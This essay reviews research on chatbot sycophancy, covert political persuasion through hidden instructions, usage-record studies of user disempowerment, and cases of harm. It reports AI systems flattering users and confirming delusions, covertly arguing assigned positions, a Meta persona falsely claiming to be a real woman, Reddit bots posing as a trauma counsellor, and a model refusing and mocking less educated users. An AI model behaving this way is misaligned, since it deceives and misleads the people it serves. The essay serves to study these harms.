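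| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary one | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary one | The ordinary one, very slightly |

People clearly prefer agreement to criticism, but there is no sign that they want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot a little less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that users always reward more flattery. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. So users looking for comfort may want more agreement than users working out a tax bill.

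The second step, training on ratings, certainly happens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, developers collect people's preferences between replies, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the chatbot to score well on those predictions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after such training. A plausible cause is that raters like agreement, but it's often unclear whether the fault lies in the predicted preferences, the way the chatbot is trained on them, or both. The best-known real case in which user ratings seem to have contributed to sycophancy is the 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew.

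Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance did not grow significantly after 2024. A steady rise would be expected if training kept rewarding the agreement users like and nothing limited it. Training may already have reached the amount of agreement users like best, or developers may be deliberately limiting it. The test covered only first replies to messages about economic decisions, so it would miss a chatbot that becomes more flattering over a long personal conversation.

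The evidence better supports a feedback loop that sustains sycophancy than one that increases it without limit. Even sycophancy that doesn't grow is harmful. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot was accurate 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. Yet people rated the objective one as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have kept the less accurate chatbot.

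Averages could also hide a feedback loop that occurs with only some users, as happened in the simulated training by Williams and colleagues. None of these preference studies reports ratings separately for weaker and stronger reasoners, so nobody knows whether weaker reasoners reward agreement more than other people do.

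## Political persuasion in ordinary use and its effect on public opinion

In the experiments on political opinions, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen issue with a chatbot. Ordinary users mostly ask about other things, such as job applications and household bills, so a company that wanted to change their politics would have to work its arguments into those conversations. Velez and colleagues tested how well that works.

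### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and saved conversations, so that people would use it much like a commercial one. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for about four weeks before the main experiment began on August 5, 2026. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions about universal basic income (UBI). Another 1,106 used the normal version, and 632 used the normal version and had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

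The covert chatbot argued against universal basic income (UBI) with 903 people, nearly all of them supporters, and for it with 519, nearly all of them opponents. It could raise UBI only once per conversation, and only if the conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. It then had to explain what UBI is and add a sentence or two of argument. The researchers chose UBI because it comes up naturally in talk about money and because they expected views on it to be easy to change.

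Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. At the end, 81% of each group answered three questions about UBI, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. The covert chatbot moved the index by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side it argued (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 0.069). Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point towards the chatbot's side, but the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point shift away from that side to a 3.7-point shift towards it. The single open conversation moved the index by 0.36 standard deviations.

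The covert effect was small even though both of the service's models were persuasive in an earlier test. In that test, the researchers had 1,000 people from an online panel discuss UBI or an unrelated topic with one of the two models. The UBI conversations moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Both effects were well above the 0.36 for the registered voters, which may mean that online panels overstate even the effect of open persuasion, though the two tests differed in other ways.

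### Why the covert chatbot did so little

Most people rarely discussed topics that gave the chatbot a chance to bring up UBI. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The chatbot raised UBI in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, so a company trying to steer opinion on those issues would have had far fewer chances.

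In September the researchers added suggested conversation starters to the service and a lead story to its daily digest, chosen because they created openings to mention UBI. All three groups saw them. Exposure then grew faster, but by the end only 60% of the covert group had seen any mention of UBI.

If the hidden instructions could affect people only through those mentions, the effect among people who saw one was 0.034 divided by 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068, because they counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The table compares these estimates with others from the same project.

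| What people experienced | Change in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---:|
| Eight weeks of the covert chatbot, averaged over everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| The same, among people who saw any mention of UBI | 0.057 |
| The same, among people the chatbot argued with because of their assignment | 0.068 |
| A paid discussion of social media with a covertly biased chatbot | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about UBI | 0.36 |

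Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the open conversation and the covert campaign. The open conversation had about ten times the effect. Excluding people the chatbot never argued with doubles the covert campaign's effect, but the open conversation's effect is still about five times as large.

Some of that difference must come from how little the covert chatbot said about UBI. It wrote a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. These also appeared while the user was busy with something else.

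Timing probably matters as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old. In an immigration experiment reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a conversation with a chatbot moved views by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 57% of that remained five weeks later. If the open UBI conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.20, and the fivefold difference would become threefold. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which would have measured this fading, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

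One of their later analyses suggests the same thing. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to argue within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, and among those it did argue with, it was about 0.14. People ended up in these groups because of what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

More exposure didn't produce more persuasion. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the top third's opinions moved no further. This result is imprecise, because the margin of error, about ±0.04 for each standard deviation of predicted opportunities, is larger than the whole average effect.

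The social media result in the table comes from a nine-day study in late July, before the covert campaign began. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for mental health. For the other half, it gave both sides. The biased version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. So a covert instruction can change people's opinions when they are already discussing the subject. The study may understate the effect because it compared the biased chatbot with a balanced one rather than with no discussion.

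Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger persuasive AI poses to democracies. These experiments pay participants to hear a political argument, such as one about basic income, whereas ordinary chatbot users can stop reading whenever they like.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, but users might notice. Even this restrained version made the chatbot seem slightly more biased or more like it was trying to persuade people, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. People were also a little less willing to keep using it. They didn't send significantly fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them for ten conversations a week, so the experiment was a poor test of whether annoyed customers would leave.

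The researchers also wrote openly persuasive replies to 437 of the messages that had led the chatbot to mention UBI. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. Training a chatbot on user approval may therefore discourage open political argument.

### Education, political knowledge and reasoning

The study, including its appendix, does not report how the effect varied by education or political knowledge. It uses education and political interest only to check that the groups were alike at the start. Heavier users of the service seemed to shift their opinions more, but most differences between subgroups were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants took no reasoning test, so these results concern people in general, not specifically those with weaker reasoning.

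A reasoning test would have helped little with the covert effect. The standard error was 0.018, so the study could reliably have detected a difference between weaker and stronger reasoners only if it was at least about 0.10 standard deviations, three times the average effect. A test would have been much more useful for the open conversation, where the study could have detected a difference of about 0.15, for instance if the weaker half had moved by 0.43 and the stronger half by 0.28.

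The sample also leaned towards people who follow politics. About 83% of the participants had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of registered voters in the three states. Those who stayed had to fill in surveys and hold conversations for months, and they knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material. The sample probably included few people who struggle with reading or rarely think about politics, and these people may be the least likely to notice an argument slipped into advice about a pay rise.

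### The dispute over laboratory and field

Two weeks before the field experiment appeared, Tadepalli (2026) asked in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* why such persuasive technology had left so few traces. Participants in a study agree to give a chatbot their attention, read long messages full of facts and trust it by default. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" because in real life most people ignore a stranger who wants to change their vote. Simon similarly argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

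Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns could buy chatbots that text thousands of voters at once in a candidate's style. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry expected these chatbots to transform campaigning, while others thought political texts would remain a limited and annoying tool whether people or chatbots wrote them. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it texted replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three long conversations for every 1,000 voters texted.

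Chen and colleagues had met the same obstacle when they advertised a conversation with a political chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered $1 for taking part. The advert reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, the researchers estimated, 57,000 votes.

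In their best-known result, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, allowing for the cost of finding willing people, compared with $100 for a video advert. Simon cites similar figures as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become. But the comparison depends heavily on how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%, but used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would lose nothing. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

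Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, which is the opposite of what effective AI persuasion would produce. But polls are wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect. Most of that money also went on adverts that AI had helped to make, which tell us little about persuasion in conversation. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on such operations gained a real audience, and some wrote replies to their own posts because they received none from others. This evidence has some value because the people behind the operations had strong motives and few scruples, but a successful covert campaign would be harder to find and so less likely to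 appear in such a report.

There is at least one counterexample, described in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, changed more minds than about 98% of the forum's human users. They also lied, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor, so some of what they did was manipulation. Linch still suspects that current AI has little effect in the world at large, and gives that impression more weight than the experiments.

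The forum's users had asked to be argued with, as have people who ask a chatbot to help them choose a candidate, so the obstacle that stopped the campaign texts doesn't apply to either group. Velez and colleagues expect people who ask a chatbot for this help to be rare and unusually interested in politics, with opinions that are hard to change. They cite Anthropic figures showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026. Still, in their own study, an open conversation moved registered voters by 0.36 standard deviations, so the effect on willing users could be large even if the effect on the whole electorate is small.

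Others reply that small shifts can decide elections. An article from Bocconi University gives the example of a five-point swing across millions of voters. The covert chatbot shifted support by about one point at most, on an issue chosen to make persuasion easy. Even so, if 40% of voters used a chatbot that covertly favoured a ballot measure, and support among them rose by one point, the measure would gain 0.4 points overall, enough to turn 49.7% into a majority. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could decide a close vote, but they expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

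They also concede that a determined company could do more than they did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, and training it to persuade might have made its arguments more effective. Their participants had used the service for only a few weeks before the covert campaign began, and may not have trusted it as much as people trust an assistant they have relied on for years.

An ordinary chatbot might also influence people without being told to persuade them. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied about 4,000 Americans in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, letting some of them discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding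 of economic concepts largely unchanged.

This supports the argument that default behaviour matters, because millions of people asking the same question could receive much the same advice. It also fits the idea that people can act on a chatbot's advice without following the reasoning behind it. But these people wanted help with a practical problem, which is different from having an opinion on basic income and not wanting it changed. The main results are averages, so they don't show whether people who understood less economics relied on the advice more.

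*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely that many times more persuasive than average. This argument can support either side. A campaign bot that hardly anyone answers will achieve little, however good its arguments are. The chatbot that people already use every day has an enormous audience, but the field experiment shows that most of that audience may seldom see a particular political argument.

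### Steering by a provider

Before these experiments, *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that public opinion could change very quickly if AI systems persuaded millions of people directly, instead of persuading a few who would then persuade others. Nobody has observed anything like this. A more specific fear is that a company, or a government with power over one, could change a popular chatbot's instructions and so influence everyone who uses it.

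An episode in May 2025 showed that someone can change a chatbot's instructions to alter what it says about politics. For several hours, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up the claim that white people in South Africa are victims of genocide. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok answered, then discussed attacks on white farmers. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

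Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself accused the country's leaders of pushing for genocide against white people, according to SpaceDaily, but that doesn't show who changed Grok's instructions. xAI promised to publish the instructions, tighten its review of changes and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

The episode is good evidence that one change can put a political message in front of a very large number of people, but it doesn't show that the message persuaded them, because no study measured users' opinions before and after. Users noticed quickly because Grok raised the subject where it plainly didn't belong. The covert UBI chatbot was much subtler and provoked only mild suspicion, but it changed opinions very little. A provider that wanted to sway users more without being noticed so quickly would need an approach between the two, and we can't tell from either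 case how much influence that approach could have before users noticed.

Governments could be more patient than companies and worry less about losing customers. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to change public opinion much and that most people will go on consuming little political news. But it calls state control over AI development a serious risk, because a government could build its preferred account of events into the technology. An eight-week experiment on a single policy can't show what would happen to people who had only ever used chatbots with that slant.

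### Less informed citizens

A provider could also influence some groups more than others. People who know little about an issue have fewer facts to resist an argument with, but they may also be less likely to discuss politics with a chatbot. Suppose 10% of well-informed citizens do so and shift by 2 points, while 4% of less informed citizens do so and shift by 6. The average shift across each whole group is then nearly the same, 0.2 points for the well-informed and 0.24 for the less informed, even though less informed users shift three times as much.

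Covert persuasion could remove that protection. A chatbot that raises policy when users ask about rent or wages reaches people who would never have asked about politics. People with less schooling may have more money problems, and would be exposed more if they often asked the chatbot about them. This could plausibly make influence unequal, but the field experiment's reported results don't test it.

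### Convergence of views

If hundreds of millions of people use a few chatbots with similar leanings, their opinions might drift towards those leanings. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. The researchers told some of them that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. Many saw little point in trying to persuade an AI because they thought its position was fixed.

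Chen and colleagues found no such difference on immigration, where their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human. People may argue back against anyone on a subject they care about, in which case Tomaino's result would apply mainly to weakly held opinions. People have many of these, and a chatbot's unplanned leanings could affect them most.

The other evidence for convergence comes from single conversations. In the experiment on economic decisions described earlier, an ordinary chatbot reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. Sycophancy works against this, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone moves people with opposite views further apart. No experiment has yet followed a whole population for long enough to show which effect is stronger. Convergence improves public opinion if people give up their separate mistakes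 for a well-supported answer, but if they all adopt the same mistake, fewer people are left to point it out.

### Loss of shared facts

People with different politics can still argue usefully if they agree on some of the facts. There is fairly strong laboratory evidence that chatbots can undermine this agreement, since they could talk people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. Costello and colleagues also found that participants rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, and afterwards reported more trust in AI. A chatbot could therefore gain credibility by misleading people. Corrections reversed the false beliefs, but people who trust the chatbot have little reason to look for a correction.

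The study of social media adds some evidence from a longer period. People who discussed the subject with a chatbot biased by a few hidden sentences of instruction were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations at first and still about 0.1 eight weeks later, when most of the effect on their other answers had faded. A week after that, it was no longer distinguishable from zero. For some people, the change seems to have lasted for weeks after the instructions were gone. The research on social media is mixed, so it's hard to say whether their views had become less accurate.

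## Usage records, surveys and case reports

People in these experiments knew they were taking part in research, and the researchers decided how the chatbot would try to influence them. Records of ordinary use also cover people who turned to a chatbot during a divorce or a breakdown, and no ethical experimenter would give those people a chatbot designed to mislead them. But the records have no comparison group, so they can't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

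### What happens in ordinary conversations

The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a person comes to hold less accurate beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

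A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for it. One model screened out conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as requests for help with code. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For instance, a chatbot letting a mistaken statistic pass counted as mild potential for distorting someone's view of reality, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. The same model also rated four "amplifying factors", features of the user's situation that might make harm more likely. The table gives the approximate rates that Anthropic published.

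| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User is vulnerable, for example in a crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| User is attached to the chatbot | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
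| User depends on it to function | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| User treats it as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

These rates are per conversation and can't be converted to rates per person. A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,140 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, which could have come from 1,140 people or from 114 people who had ten each. The researchers also estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily, assuming its users and behaviour are like Claude's.

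The ratings are rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and someone who rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe. The figures are good enough to show that severe cases are rare and mild ones fairly common, but probably not whether the true severe rate is 1 in 1,300 or 1 in 2,000.

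Rates differed widely between subjects, which an average over all conversations doesn't show. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with them, and outright fabrication was rare. In one group of severe conversations, people described ordinary events such as technical glitches and social media activity as signs of a conspiracy against them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. Most users sought this validation and built on it, so the distortion tended to grow as the conversation went on. The pattern resembles the spirals in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.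 Conversations that risked distorting value judgements or actions were steadier. People asked whether a partner was manipulative or what to text an ex, accepted the answer and returned with another question.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. That is roughly a tenth as many as had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most expressed no regret. Signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations, typically when a user regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have no particular reason to return and say so.

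### Vulnerable users and poor reasoners

All four amplifying factors were associated with more potential for disempowerment, and the rates generally rose with the severity of the factor. This is the study's most direct evidence about who is at risk, but it is limited because the same model rated the factor and the outcome from the same transcript, and the definitions overlap. For example, a user who tells the chatbot "you know better than me" counts as treating it as an authority, while one who says they trust only its ethical guidance counts as having severely distorted value judgements. A user inclined to say the first is quite likely to say the second, so some of the association comes from the definitions.

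Reasoning ability is not one of the factors. The model's concept of vulnerability includes "compromised decision-making capacity", but most of the people it labelled vulnerable were isolated, in difficult relationships or struggling with their mental health. Transcripts show these problems because people talk about them. Hardly anyone tells a chatbot that they are bad at spotting flaws in arguments, and a clumsy message might come from a poor reasoner, someone tired or someone writing in a second language. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that people in distress have more of these conversations, but it provides no evidence either way about weaker reasoners.

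### What users reward

Some of Claude's users rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations more favourably than average.

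We would expect this if people can recognise a bad text message after sending it but can't recognise a false belief while they hold it. If so, there is also reason to doubt that a company can detect harm from false beliefs through user ratings. However, the people who give ratings aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply to the same message.

The experiments on flattery did not settle whether training on preferences makes the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this question by writing 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies and generating 32 replies to each. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict which reply is better, to select the best reply to each prompt. This selection did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. However, that preference model was trained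 to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a company trains on raw approval.

Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. But as models make fewer simple mistakes, people may stop sending ratings about them, which would increase the share of ratings from emotional conversations even if nothing else had changed. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

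### Half a million users a week

OpenAI counts people instead of conversations. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people fall into more than one group, so the three figures can't be added together.

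ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Decoder calculated that the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania amounted to 560,000 people, and that 0.15% of users amounted to 1.2 million.

Many of these possible cases could be false alarms. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases, and when a condition is very rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose its system catches 80% of users who really show these signs and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others. Among 800 million users, it would produce 400,000 false alarms, and only 160,000 of the 560,000 flagged users would be real cases. The true total, including those it missed, would be 200,000. OpenAI hasn't published the error rates needed to do this calculation properly.

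The figures show that a very large number of people talk to a chatbot while their judgement may be impaired. A fault that affects only 1% of conversations with people showing signs of psychosis or mania could still reach thousands of them every week. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because among any 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them will write about it to a chatbot.

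### Four days of an over-agreeable model

Such a fault can reach all users quickly, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another day.

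Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the model anyway. It later wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier.

The episode was a missed opportunity for research. Hundreds of millions of people had access to a more flattering chatbot for a few days and then lost it, through no choice of their own. A company with the right records could have compared what users believed or did in those days with the weeks before and after. OpenAI's two reports describe how the model behaved and how the company came to release it, but not what happened to the people who used it or whether some kinds of people fared worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*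 on the episode responded to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them into a spiral. Such stories can't establish the newer model's effect, because they don't show how many similar conversations would have gone wrong with the older one.

### Worse answers for less educated users

Chatbots may also treat weaker reasoners differently from other users. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by giving three models multiple-choice questions along with a short description of the person asking. One described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described a man from a Russian village who fished, repaired old cars and had little schooling. The questions came from two sets, one of 1,000 on school science and one of 817 on common misconceptions.

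The most careful comparison used pairs of descriptions that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No description | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
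| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude did slightly worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference with these descriptions, but with another set it scored two to three percentage points lower on science questions for less educated users. Llama, a much smaller model, did worse with all four descriptions than with none, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. But with the other set, it got about 90% of science questions right for highly educated users and about 75% for less educated ones. The descriptions in that set differed in more than education, because the researchers based only the highly educated ones on real people's profiles.

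Part of Claude's drop came from refusals, which count as failures to give the right answer. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions that came without a user description. It declined to tell the man from the Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, partly because, it said, the question had nothing to do with fishing or village life. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users.

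Lower accuracy would do the most damage to people who can't spot the mistakes. For example, if a chatbot were wrong 6% of the time for a well-educated user who notices half of its errors, that user would believe a wrong answer 3% of the time. If it were wrong 8% of the time for a less educated user who notices a quarter of its errors, that user would believe a wrong answer 6% of the time, twice as often, although the chatbot's accuracy differs by only two percentage points.

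Education isn't the same as reasoning ability, though, and no real users took part. Few people give a chatbot a short biography of themselves, but the researchers chose this design partly because chatbots had begun to store facts about their users, which could have a similar effect. They also admit that their model-written descriptions were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

### Newer models

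All three models are well out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models, but several studies have tested parts of it, with much less dramatic results.

In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of the questions instead of describing the person asking. They had one model rewrite medical exam questions in the style of people with different levels of literacy, while keeping every clinical fact, and then had GPT-5.4-mini answer them. GPT-5.4-mini got 82.4% right in the low-literacy wording and 83.4% when the original question came with expert instructions to reason systematically. That was the only significant difference between any two versions, and it is only partly about literacy, since the expert version added those instructions.

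The gap of one question in a hundred is reassuring, and the experiment shows that GPT-5.4-mini handles plain wording well. But a less literate user needs more than that. A real patient who struggles to explain things may leave out the symptom that matters, while the rewritten questions always included it.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese requests for help with writing, had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 34 open models a sample of 5,000. Poor organisation and limited vocabulary in a request carried over into the reply, but spelling mistakes hardly did. Less fluent requests also got worse replies overall. Raising one aspect of a request's fluency by one point on a four-point scale improved the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so moving from the bottom of the fluency scale to the top would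 add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Another model scored the replies, and its scores correlated at 0.55 with people's, so the existence of the effect is more certain than its size. The scores measure the quality of writing, not whether users were told something false.

Less educated users may not always get a worse service. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that four models gave students simpler explanations if their profile mentioned a low income or a less prestigious college. The study treats this as a harm, and income is a poor guide to what a student can follow. But McGuire's account of persuasion implies that a simpler explanation could be better for someone who would otherwise be lost.

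*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes tests in which a Llama model gave up correct answers more readily when it judged the user to be educated, even though the user offered no argument. The model was therefore firmer and more accurate with less educated users, but that firmness is a disadvantage when the chatbot is wrong and the user is trying to correct it. If newer models behave this way too, sycophancy could be a bigger problem for educated people than for others, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

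### Who asks chatbots for advice

A chatbot can only mislead people who use it, and surveys suggest that less educated adults have used chatbots less. The Pew Research Center asked Americans in early 2025 whether they had ever used ChatGPT. The figures for each group were:

| Group | Had used ChatGPT |
|---|---:|
| Aged 18–29 | 58% |
| Aged 30–49 | 41% |
| Aged 50–64 | 25% |
| Aged 65 and over | 10% |
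| Postgraduate degree | 52% |
| Bachelor's degree | 51% |
| Some college | 33% |
| High school or less | 18% |

This difference in exposure could easily outweigh a difference in susceptibility. If users with no more than a high school education were twice as likely to be misled as users with postgraduate degrees, more postgraduates per thousand would still have been misled, because they were nearly three times as likely to have used the chatbot. But use has grown a great deal since early 2025, and the protection of not using chatbots will disappear as use spreads to nearly everyone.

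Having used ChatGPT also doesn't mean relying on it for advice. McBain and colleagues (2025), in JAMA Network Open, asked 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had turned to a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous. About 13% overall had, and 22% of those aged 18 to 21. Of all those who had, roughly two-thirds asked at least once a month, and 93% found the advice helpful. Given the ratings from Claude's users, the 93% figure shows little more than that young people like the advice.

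Age may affect trust as well as use. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, found that 27% of those aged 13 and 14 trusted AI companions' advice, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Younger teenagers' reasoning is less mature, so the difference fits the idea that weaker reasoners trust chatbots more. But it could equally reflect inexperience, and the survey did not test reasoning.

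### A death on the way to meet a chatbot

Individual cases are the best evidence of how a conversation leads to serious harm, since surveys and usage records contain little information about this. The case most directly relevant to impaired judgement is the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, which Reuters reported in August 2025.

Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man living in New Jersey, had had cognitive difficulties since a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost while walking near his home. He began talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. According to the messages his family showed Reuters, the chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to an apartment in New York, and gave him an address. His wife tried to stop him from going. In March 2025 he set out in the dark to catch a train, fell, and died of his injuries three days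 later.

The messages are strong evidence of what the chatbot told Wongbandue and why he was travelling. It is a very plausible inference that his impairment made the difference, because the chat was labelled as AI. A healthy adult could have concluded from the labels and the unlikely story that nobody was waiting in New York. Wongbandue seems to have been unable to make an ordinary check on whether someone was real, which requires no reasoning about a complicated argument. Attention checks would have excluded him from most experiments on persuasion.

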